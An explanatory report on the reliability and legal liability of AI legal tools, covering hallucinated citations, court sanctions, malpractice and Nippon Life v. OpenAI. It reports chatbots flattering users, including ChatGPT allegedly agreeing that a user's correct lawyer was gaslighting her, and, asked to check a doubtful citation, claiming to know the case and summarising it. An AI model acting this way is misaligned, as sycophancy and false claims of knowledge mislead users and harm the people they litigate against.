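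The committee's other example is a tool that summarises many long contracts. If a lawyer has checked its summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer need not always read the rest. How reassuring this is depends on how many contracts the lawyer checked. If 20 randomly chosen contracts show no errors, the error rate could still be up to about 14%, by the same 95% calculation as for audits. Among 500 contracts, that would mean up to about 70 wrong summaries. This may be acceptable for sorting documents, but not if one missed clause could stop a company sale.

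Lawyers have much less flexibility with court filings, because their duties to the court apply to every authority they cite, even when they use tools sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), counsel had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill quotes the appeals court's warning that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

A lawyer still has a duty to check an AI answer even when the model has a good benchmark score or its vendor says expert lawyers trained it. That information can help a firm choose a tool or decide what to test first. But a benchmark measures how well a model answers other people's questions, and a model with 99% accuracy still gives one client in 100 a wrong answer, so the lawyer has to find out whether the answer for this client is correct.

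### The Charlotin database

The best-known record of failures is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

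Many of these cases don't involve lawyers. When Vaquill analysed the data in October 2026, 885 of the database's 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 then covered. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction, because the database also includes warnings. Where the entry gave a monetary amount, the median was $3,000.

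Most entries don't identify the AI tool. Among the 117 lawyer entries that do, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. A firm that banned only ChatGPT would miss part of the problem. These numbers don't show which tool is safest, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with each.

The database also misses every error that no judge discussed. A fake case in a letter to a client won't appear unless it later causes trouble in court, and a dispute may settle before anyone checks the brief, so the total can't give an error rate. Counts also vary with the definition. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by October, while Charlotin's database had 59 from Britain in June. Ziua News reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least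 25 in England and Wales in 2026 alone.

Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, although he has developed a tool for detecting them. He counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, though the counts for recent quarters may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models.

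As models invent fewer cases, a larger share of their remaining errors may be citations of real cases that don't support the argument. These errors are harder to detect, and they aren't necessarily becoming rarer.

### Sanctions in 2025 and 2026

Large firms make these mistakes too. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California case that the High Court of Justice summarised in Ayinde, lawyers at the international firm K&L Gates failed to check research others had sent them. When the judge questioned two citations in their brief, the lawyers removed them and filed a new version that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The plaintiff's two law firms had to pay about $31,100 in total.

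Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors (Blaze News, *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI*, 2026). The firm attributed some of them to clerical mistakes.

The *Flycatcher* lawyer filed false citations three times, including in the response to the court's demand for an explanation. Greenberg Traurig notes that Judge Failla had to find bad faith to impose sanctions on the court's own initiative, and she found it. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

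In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases, misrepresented seven real ones and made false statements to a judge about where the citations came from, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026). The court also considered harm to clients and a wider pattern of misconduct, so the suspension isn't a typical penalty for fake citations alone.

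Judges often treat how a lawyer responds to a discovered error as seriously as the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose the error's source. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the recorded penalties came to $110,204, an Oregon federal court called it a cover-up to remove fake cases but keep the statements of law they had supported.

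### Do lawyers catch the mistakes?

Experiments show that AI can make legal work faster, but they provide less evidence about whether people notice its errors. In the experiment on default judgments, law students who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average legal requirement. These gains were smaller than the best results. The students also had more time and resources than real court staff, who spend about four minutes on a case.

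*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* summarises earlier trials. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students drafting assignments and found that GPT-4 saved them a lot of time but had little or no effect on the quality of their work. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students work with legal complaints. AI highlighting in the original document cut their time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

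Higher average accuracy doesn't prove that people are catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose students are right 85% of the time on their own and the tool is right 92% of the time. Students who copied every answer would improve by seven percentage points without catching any of its errors. They would also miss some questions they would have answered correctly alone, which is the main danger of trusting the tool too much.

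Earlier experiments cited in the default-judgment paper found that free-form explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while checkable evidence can reduce this effect. The paper's assistant therefore highlights the relevant quotations and tables in the original court files. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes similar software that points out omissions and unsupported claims in an AI summary for a person to review.

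*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that when experienced public defenders in New Jersey put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, the main failures included wrong or invented references and answers that missed the legal context. The paper also cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. The interviews recorded opinions and did not test how well the defenders could find errors.

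### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Critics of legal AI argue that a lawyer who checks an answer properly may spend as much time as the tool saved. Suppose a memo takes ten hours by hand: three to find the sources, three to read them and four to write. With an AI draft, the lawyer spends three hours reading its sources and two correcting it, which saves five hours. But finding what the draft missed requires a fresh three-hour search, which reduces the saving to two hours. If that search turns up a case that undermines the argument, reading it and rewriting the memo could easily take three more hours, bringing the total to eleven, one more than doing the work by hand.

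The usual reply is that careful lawyers always had to read their sources, so most of this checking isn't extra work. Checking can also be far quicker than doing the work, as when a tool finds every change-of-control clause in a contract and links to the page. The default-judgment experiment supports this reply, because the students saved 25.9% of their time even after counting the time they spent reviewing the assistant's recommendations. But they had a fixed list of requirements and all the documents in front of them, and lawyers doing legal research rarely have either. Nielsen's results suggest that the gain also depends on the format of the tool's output. Readers see a highlighted passage in its context, but they have to go back to the document if they doubt a summary.

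A firm can measure how much time AI saves on each kind of task by recording the total time spent, including corrections and further searches. If a task saves time only when lawyers skip the checks, AI isn't yet worth using for it. The long-term effects on lawyers' skills are harder to measure. *Βρετανία* (2026), from the Greek news site topontiki.gr, reports a warning from the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales that people may gradually lose the ability to recognise a wrong answer. A junior lawyer who only ever corrects AI drafts may never learn to notice a missing issue.

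### When a mistake becomes malpractice

Malpractice, or professional negligence, is a client's claim against a lawyer for careless work. The client must prove a duty, a breach of it, and a loss that the breach caused. Suppose the tank buyer consults a lawyer on day 21. The lawyer passes on an AI's answer that the text message was valid notice, so the buyer doesn't send a letter. A court later rejects the buyer's $40,000 claim because a text isn't "written".

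The lawyer owed the buyer a duty of care after taking on the case. Using AI wasn't a breach, but failing to read the clause and recommend a letter probably was. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* treats AI falsehoods as a foreseeable risk, so a lawyer can't easily argue that the error was a surprise. But a lawyer who checks the law and gives a defensible answer isn't negligent merely because a court later disagrees.

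Causation depends on when the buyer discovered the defect. If that was day 10, a letter sent by day 24 would have saved the claim. If it was day 1, the deadline had passed before the buyer called the lawyer, so the bad advice made no difference. American courts generally ask whether the buyer would probably have won the original case. If so, the lawyer owes the full $40,000, and otherwise nothing. English courts often value the lost chance instead, so a 60% chance of winning would be worth $24,000.

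A court can punish a lawyer for fake citations even if the client loses nothing. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers win despite hallucinations because their underlying argument was right. In *Flycatcher*, by contrast, the client lost by default judgment because of the lawyer's conduct. Even there, a client who sued for malpractice would usually need to show that the defence had a real chance of succeeding.

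Malpractice insurance generally covers negligent legal work, even when the mistake came from an AI program. But policies commonly exclude fines, sanctions and dishonest conduct, so a lawyer may have to pay personally if a court finds that they acted in bad faith. English solicitors must carry insurance on minimum terms that limit which exclusions an insurer can add. American firms have less protection of this kind and need to check their policies for exclusions that mention AI. They also need to answer any questions about AI on the insurance application accurately, because a false answer may give the insurer a reason to refuse a claim.

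## Who is liable when no lawyer reviews the answer?

A client who loses money because a lawyer passed on a wrong AI answer can sue the lawyer, but many people now use AI without a lawyer. Suppose the tank buyer asks a chatbot whether the text message was valid notice, the chatbot answers that it was, and the buyer never sends a letter. The buyer can then sue only the company that runs the chatbot, and courts haven't settled when such a company has to pay.

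### How many people go to court with AI's help

The best figures come from US federal courts, where anyone may sue without a lawyer ("pro se"). Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share of self-represented cases rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They also ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The software flagged one of the 800 from before ChatGPT's release, 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% of those from early 2026.

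Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a lower figure, 13.9%. The study scored complaints on how even their sentence lengths were, how often they used words typical of AI writing, and how varied their vocabulary was. Some complaints scored high before ChatGPT existed, so the 13.9% is the increase over that earlier level. It covers only complaints that people wrote without a court form, in civil rights cases and a group of other cases based on statutes.

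Press reports sometimes attribute a figure above 18% to both studies, but only Shah and Levy's supports it. The two results are compatible because Cohen-Sasson's average starts in November 2022, when few people had yet used AI for this. If Shah and Levy's sample had about 200 complaints from 2026, the true share that year could be between about 13% and 24%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls detection software a suspect research method. The software can't show how someone used AI, and it misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves. It may also flag people who had a good case and needed help with the language. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, one plaintiff who speaks English as a second language called AI "a game changer".

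The flagged complaints looked more professional but did no better in court. They had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for the others. Cohen-Sasson reports that courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% of the cases that reached a clear judgment, against 8.4% for the rest, but the 6.4% is based on about three wins in 47 cases, too few for a reliable comparison.

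The higher dismissal rate may reflect more weak claims rather than good cases spoiled by AI. When drafting takes almost no effort, people can file weak claims that they would once have dropped. A chatbot that agrees with its user may also make a weak claim seem strong. Cohen-Sasson suggests both explanations, but the study's data can't distinguish between them.

### Do people trust the advice?

Eike Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments, published in 2025, in which 288 members of the public read legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's, but when they knew, they were about equally willing to act on either. They could tell the two apart only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

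Those experiments measured whether people would act on advice, not whether they could tell it was wrong. A layperson can look up whether a cited case exists, but noticing a missing issue is much harder. The tank buyer, for example, would have to know already that a text message may not count as "written". Asking the chatbot to check its own work can make matters worse. When an insurer's lawyers asked ChatGPT about a doubtful citation in an opponent's court papers, its output included a claim to know the case and a summary of it.

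### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. The case is among the first over whether an AI company is liable for a chatbot's legal work. The account below is based on the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), so most of it is one side's allegation.

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. The insurer, Nippon, paid her benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow from 2019 until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and the parties settled in January 2024. Nippon made a payment, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means she could not bring it again.

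A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to challenge the settlement. The lawyer replied that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. She uploaded the reply to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said yes, and she dismissed her lawyers. ChatGPT then drafted a motion to reopen the case, arguing among other things that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

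After that motion she filed 21 more, along with a subpoena and eight notices and statements. In February 2025 the court refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit she had just begun against two other companies. By March 2026 she had filed 44 motions and similar papers in that case, and 14 requests that the court accept certain facts without proof, with one filing included in both counts. Nippon alleges that she used ChatGPT for all of them and that answering them cost it about $300,000.

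One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 federal decision about arbitration of employee benefits disputes. The cited volume and page lead to an unrelated overtime pay case, and Nippon calls the decision a complete invention. But Law360 found that the Supreme Court of Illinois decided a case of that name in 2011, about whether the computer company Gateway could force customers into arbitration. The citation therefore seems to combine a real case name with a false court, date and subject, which makes it harder for a layperson to detect than a wholly invented one.

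Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI. The first is interference with a contract. To win on this claim, Nippon has to prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally persuaded Dela Torre to break it without justification, causing Nippon a loss. The second is abuse of process, which means using court procedures for an improper purpose, such as harassment. Nippon accuses Dela Torre of the abuse and OpenAI of helping her, but it did not sue her in this case. The third is practising law without a licence. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

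In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool" that predicts words from statistics. Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) reports two more of OpenAI's arguments, that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require, and that the chatbot helps people who can't get a lawyer.

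OpenAI can consistently praise ChatGPT's legal help and describe it as a word predictor, although Kalish thinks the two positions conflict. A tax calculator also helps people without intending anything. Nippon gives a better reply to OpenAI by pointing out that the defendant is the company, which designed the tool and can have intentions. Nippon alleges that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep users engaged and knew about Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring systems. It would need evidence of both, since a company that stores millions of conversations doesn't necessarily know what is in any one of them.

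Nippon's own dates also weaken the first claim. Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and by Nippon's account she began using ChatGPT for legal help around 7 January. ChatGPT may have encouraged her and done the drafting, but she already had the idea. Nippon's argument about the number of filings is stronger, because a person with no legal training and injured hands could hardly have written so many alone.

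The February 2025 order is the only court finding in this account. It settles that Dela Torre had no good reason to reopen her case, but it doesn't decide whether OpenAI is responsible for her attempt. OpenAI's motion to dismiss still appeared to be undecided in early December 2026. Even if OpenAI loses that motion, Nippon won't have proved anything about ChatGPT, because a judge deciding such a motion assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim.

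### Why the choice of Illinois statute matters

Illinois has two statutes on practising law without a licence. The Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s, bars any "person" from practising without one. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls the 1917 act the obvious fit for a company like OpenAI, but Nippon sued under the Attorney Act.

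OpenAI is plainly a corporation, so it would hardly matter under the 1917 act whether ChatGPT is a "person". Under the Attorney Act, OpenAI can argue that the legislature meant unlicensed individuals. Nippon can reasonably respond that Illinois statutes often use "person" to include companies, and that its definition of legal practice comes from a 1933 decision against a taxpayers' association.

If OpenAI wins on the word "person", the ruling may leave largely unresolved whether a chatbot's advice counts as legal practice, and somebody could bring the same complaint under the 1917 act. The choice also affects what Nippon can recover. The part of the Attorney Act that Nippon quotes makes unlicensed practice a contempt of court and doesn't mention compensation for the other side in a lawsuit, so Nippon may need to win one of its first two claims to get its $300,000 back.

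### What a misled user would have to prove

Nippon was the user's opponent, so a user who lost money by following the advice would have a different case. Suppose the tank buyer had a good claim worth $40,000 and lost it because the chatbot said no letter was necessary. The buyer could try suing on five legal grounds.

| Ground | What the buyer must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized practice of law | The company gave legal advice without a licence, and the law allows users to sue for it | Enforcement often belongs to courts and public officials |
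| Negligence | The company owed the buyer a duty of care and broke it, causing the loss | Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | The chatbot is a product, and a defect in it caused the harm | The same rule on financial loss, and doubt about whether a chatbot is a product |
| Misleading claims | The company misled customers about the service in a way that mattered to them | Vague praise and prominent warnings |
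| Contract | The company broke a promise in its terms | The terms may promise little and limit compensation |

The rule on financial loss is a serious obstacle in Illinois. In the leading case, *Moorman Manufacturing Co. v. National Tank Co.* (1982), a steel grain storage tank cracked and its owner sued for the cost of repairs and the loss of its use. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the owner could not recover such losses through negligence or product liability and had to rely on the contract of sale. One of the exceptions covers businesses that carelessly give false information to guide other people's business dealings. A buyer who relied on a chatbot would try to use that exception, and the chatbot's owner would argue that it sells software rather than information.

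As in a malpractice case, the buyer would have to prove that the bad answer caused the loss. Negligence also requires a standard of care. If the court compared the chatbot with a competent lawyer, failing to recommend a letter would probably be a breach. If it compared the company with other careful software developers, the buyer would need evidence about the company's testing, such as proof that it had never checked the chatbot's answers on electronic notices. OpenAI is already resisting a professional standard in another field, arguing in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

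Most current product liability claims against chatbot companies concern deaths and injuries, so the rule on financial loss doesn't stop them. OpenAI argued in a Florida court in October 2026 that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In 2025, a Florida federal judge had taken a different approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app but distinguished them from claims about the ideas it expressed. A claim over bad legal advice looks more like the second kind, unless the buyer can trace the advice to a design choice such as training the model to please its users.

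Lawsuits over medical advice may produce the first useful rulings on unlicensed practice by AI. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it planned how she should reduce her medication (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A ruling for the parents wouldn't bind a court deciding a case on legal advice, but that court could adopt its reasoning.

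### Where information ends and advice begins

Anyone may publish general information about the law, but giving advice about one person's situation usually requires a licence. For example, "In Texas, a clause that requires written notice requires some kind of writing" is information, while "Your text message may not count, so send the seller a letter before day 24" is advice.

This distinction works well for books, because the author doesn't know the reader's problem. A chatbot can produce either sentence in the same conversation, depending on how much the user tells it. A user who gets only general information can paste in the contract and ask what it means for day 20.

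Long before ChatGPT, customers in Missouri argued in *Janson v. LegalZoom* that a website for preparing legal documents was practising law. The site asked questions, a program put the answers into a document, and employees who weren't lawyers reviewed it. According to Law360, the court let the case continue and wrote that using a computer program in place of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction". A chatbot company could argue that its case is different because LegalZoom's customers had paid for a finished document and its employees took part. But a chatbot can also do more than fill in a form, since it can choose the legal argument.

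Nippon relies on a very wide definition from the Illinois courts, which includes all advice to clients on matters connected with the law. Read literally, this would cover a friend who tells the buyer to send a letter. A court would have to either explain why a general-purpose chatbot must refuse to discuss a parking fine or find a narrower test. It could ask whether the company offers the service for legal problems. That would put more responsibility on a company that sells a "legal assistant" than on one whose general chatbot answers a legal question, even if both give the same answer.

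### Disclaimers and usage policies

Chatbot companies often tell users not to rely on their products for legal advice. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its policies to bar users from obtaining tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved. Nippon Life alleges that the terms did not prohibit this before, and treats the change as evidence that OpenAI had known about such use. A lawyer interviewed by Law360 expects the new rule to protect OpenAI in cases brought by future users.

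OpenAI's terms may help it against users, who accept them, but Nippon never did, and a contract between OpenAI and Dela Torre can't take away a third party's claims. A rule for users also doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) says Nippon complains that OpenAI changed its terms and did not build safeguards into the system. A court may give little weight to a warning if the chatbot then answers the forbidden question confidently and in detail.

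In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer amounted to the practice of law. The state legislature responded by exempting software and similar products that clearly and conspicuously state that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. Legislators were thinking of forms and self-help programs, so it is uncertain whether the exemption covers a model that composes a new answer for each user. If it does, the tank buyer could not base a claim in Texas on unauthorized practice, provided the disclaimer was clear and conspicuous.

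A limit on compensation may matter more than a warning. If the terms cap the company's liability at what the customer paid over the past year, a customer with a $20 monthly subscription could recover at most $240 of the $40,000. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses against consumers, and the rules vary widely by jurisdiction.

### Free speech and Section 230

American companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. The judge in *Garcia* declined, early in the case, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. OpenAI faces the same dispute in Florida, where the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting argues that free speech can't protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

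Even if the answers count as speech, states may regulate professional advice to some extent. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers without law licences to advise people sued by debt collectors. In 2022, a federal judge stopped New York from enforcing its licensing rules against the volunteers. An appeals court set that order aside in 2025 because the judge had applied too strict a test, and sent the case back to be reconsidered under a more lenient one. If volunteers giving free advice have only moderate protection for their speech, a company selling automated advice will find it hard to claim more.

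Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services a different defence. They are not liable as publishers for information that somebody else provided. If a stranger on a discussion site told the tank buyer that texts always count as written notice, the site would normally be immune. But the immunity doesn't cover information that the service helped create or develop.

A chatbot company might say that its model only rearranges what other people wrote in prompts and training data. The buyer would reply that only the model wrote the sentence about the text message, and that the company trained the model. The buyer's argument seems stronger for an original answer than for a passage the chatbot quotes from a website. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the immunity may not protect content generated by AI, but the court did not decide the question,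 and the law remains unsettled.

### The DoNotPay order and "trained by lawyers"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was able to act against DoNotPay without resolving any of this. DoNotPay is a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. Under the final order of February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It is also prohibited from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

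DoNotPay settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The agency objected that the company had promised a lawyer's performance without comparing the service with lawyers' work, and it didn't need to show that a particular customer had lost a case. A developer that wants to make such a promise therefore needs a test like the ones lawyers grade, on the tasks it advertises. A high score on multiple-choice questions would be poor support for a claim about drafting letters.

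States can use similar laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Those cases aren't about legal advice, but a case over misleading claims about legal advice could likewise avoid the argument about what counts as practising law.

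"Trained by lawyers" is a weaker promise than "robot lawyer", and it may mean only that lawyers wrote the criteria for an AI grader. Users will probably take it to mean that the answers are about as reliable as a lawyer's. If a company knows this and has no evidence that the answers are that reliable, the phrase could mislead even though it is literally true. Users could better judge reliability from a statement such as "Lawyers graded 2,000 answers about Texas contracts, and specialists found errors in 4% of a later sample."

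Under ordinary rules, the lawyers who grade those answers usually seem to owe no duty to the people who later use the model. A lawyer normally takes on a client by agreeing to help someone, or by letting that person reasonably believe the lawyer has agreed. A grader who picked answer A over answer B months ago has never heard of the tank buyer and can't know when the buyer saw the rust. The grader also doesn't control how the developer uses the judgment, and it would be very hard to connect one vote among thousands to one bad answer.

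The position could be different for a lawyer who appears in an advertisement and vouches for the model's answers, because that invites the public to rely on them. American conduct rules also forbid lawyers to help others practise law without a licence. If a court found that a chatbot's answers amounted to unlicensed practice, it might have to consider the lawyers who trained the model. Both points are inferences from general rules, and it is unclear whether any court or ethics committee has applied those rules to graders.

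### The European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a European user can avoid the argument OpenAI is making in Florida. The user still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, although courts may presume some of these when the technical evidence is too complex.

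Someone who only loses money through bad legal advice can't claim under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. Under its preamble, purely economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. The tank buyer's lost $40,000 claim is a loss of this kind. A company that bought the tank could not claim in any case, since only natural persons can.

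Wrong information may also not count as a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also distinguishes information from products. A chatbot company could argue that its software works properly and that only the information was wrong. A claimant could reply that the software's purpose is to produce correct answers.

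The European Commission proposed separate rules to make negligence claims over AI easier, but abandoned them in 2025. A misled user therefore has to rely on national contract and negligence law, or on consumer law if the company made misleading claims. National rules on financial loss differ considerably, so the same answer could lead to compensation in one member state and none in another.

### Bills and licensed AI services

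When Nippon sued, New York legislators were considering a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The right to sue would remove one of the buyer's main obstacles. But the ban might not cover a chatbot that says it isn't a lawyer and gives the same bad advice.

Regulators can also license the service. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services mainly through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, from the first reminder letter to the documents for a hearing. The system needs the client's approval before each step, and the regulator said the system would not propose case law because it might invent cases. Named solicitors remain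 accountable for the work and the firm must carry insurance, so a client who loses money through a bad letter can sue someone who is able to pay.

Some of Garfield's safety comes from its narrow scope. Debt claims follow a standard procedure, and the firm can test the same few documents repeatedly. A general chatbot would be much harder to license this way because it answers questions about divorce and immigration as well as unpaid invoices.

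Utah and Arizona have loosened their rules for legal services more generally. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has let approved companies try out services that the ordinary rules would forbid, while collecting data on harm to customers. Arizona ended its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021. It now licenses firms with non-lawyer owners, and each firm must have a lawyer responsible for compliance. Arizona's change makes it easier for a technology company to own a law firm, but it doesn't license the company's chatbot to practise law.

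### Protection or access?

Supporters of licensing argue that clients can't judge legal work for themselves and may discover a mistake only after a deadline has passed. A lawyer can tell a client not to sue and has a reputation to lose if the advice is bad. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, told Law360 that legal aid lawyers disappoint people all day by telling them what they can't do. Dela Torre's lawyer did the same, and if Nippon's account is right, ChatGPT's answers led Dela Torre to reject correct advice.

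Bad advice also costs other people money. Nippon's lawyers had to answer dozens of filings, and courts have to process such filings too. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases in the second quarter of 2025 produced 158% more docket entries (records of filings, orders and other events) per court in their first 180 days than such cases did before AI spread. Georgetown Law objects that calling this a burden blames people for using the only help they can afford.

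The argument for access depends on what people would do without a chatbot. In a 2022 report, the Legal Services Corporation found that low-income Americans got no help or too little help for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Suppose 100 tank buyers can't afford a lawyer, and only 30 of them would think to send a letter on their own. If a chatbot gives 80 of them the right advice and everyone follows what it tells them, 80 send a letter instead of 30. But some of the 20 who get the wrong answer might have sent a letter without the chatbot. An error rate alone therefore can't settle whether a service should be legal.

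It is less clear who benefits in practice. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Over the same period, self-represented filings rose from an average of 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter. By these figures, filings with a fee waiver rose from about 1,760 to 2,310 per quarter. So more poor people are going to court without a lawyer, but the number of better-off people doing so has grown faster.

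The order Nippon wants would stop OpenAI from practising law anywhere in Illinois. Under the wide definition Nippon cites, this could prevent ChatGPT from telling a tank buyer there to send a letter. Making OpenAI pay for losses caused by careless design would let the service continue and give the company a reason to find its errors, but courts would have to relax the rule on financial loss. OpenAI might then refuse the questions it expects to cause the most lawsuits, including some questions from people who have nobody else to ask.
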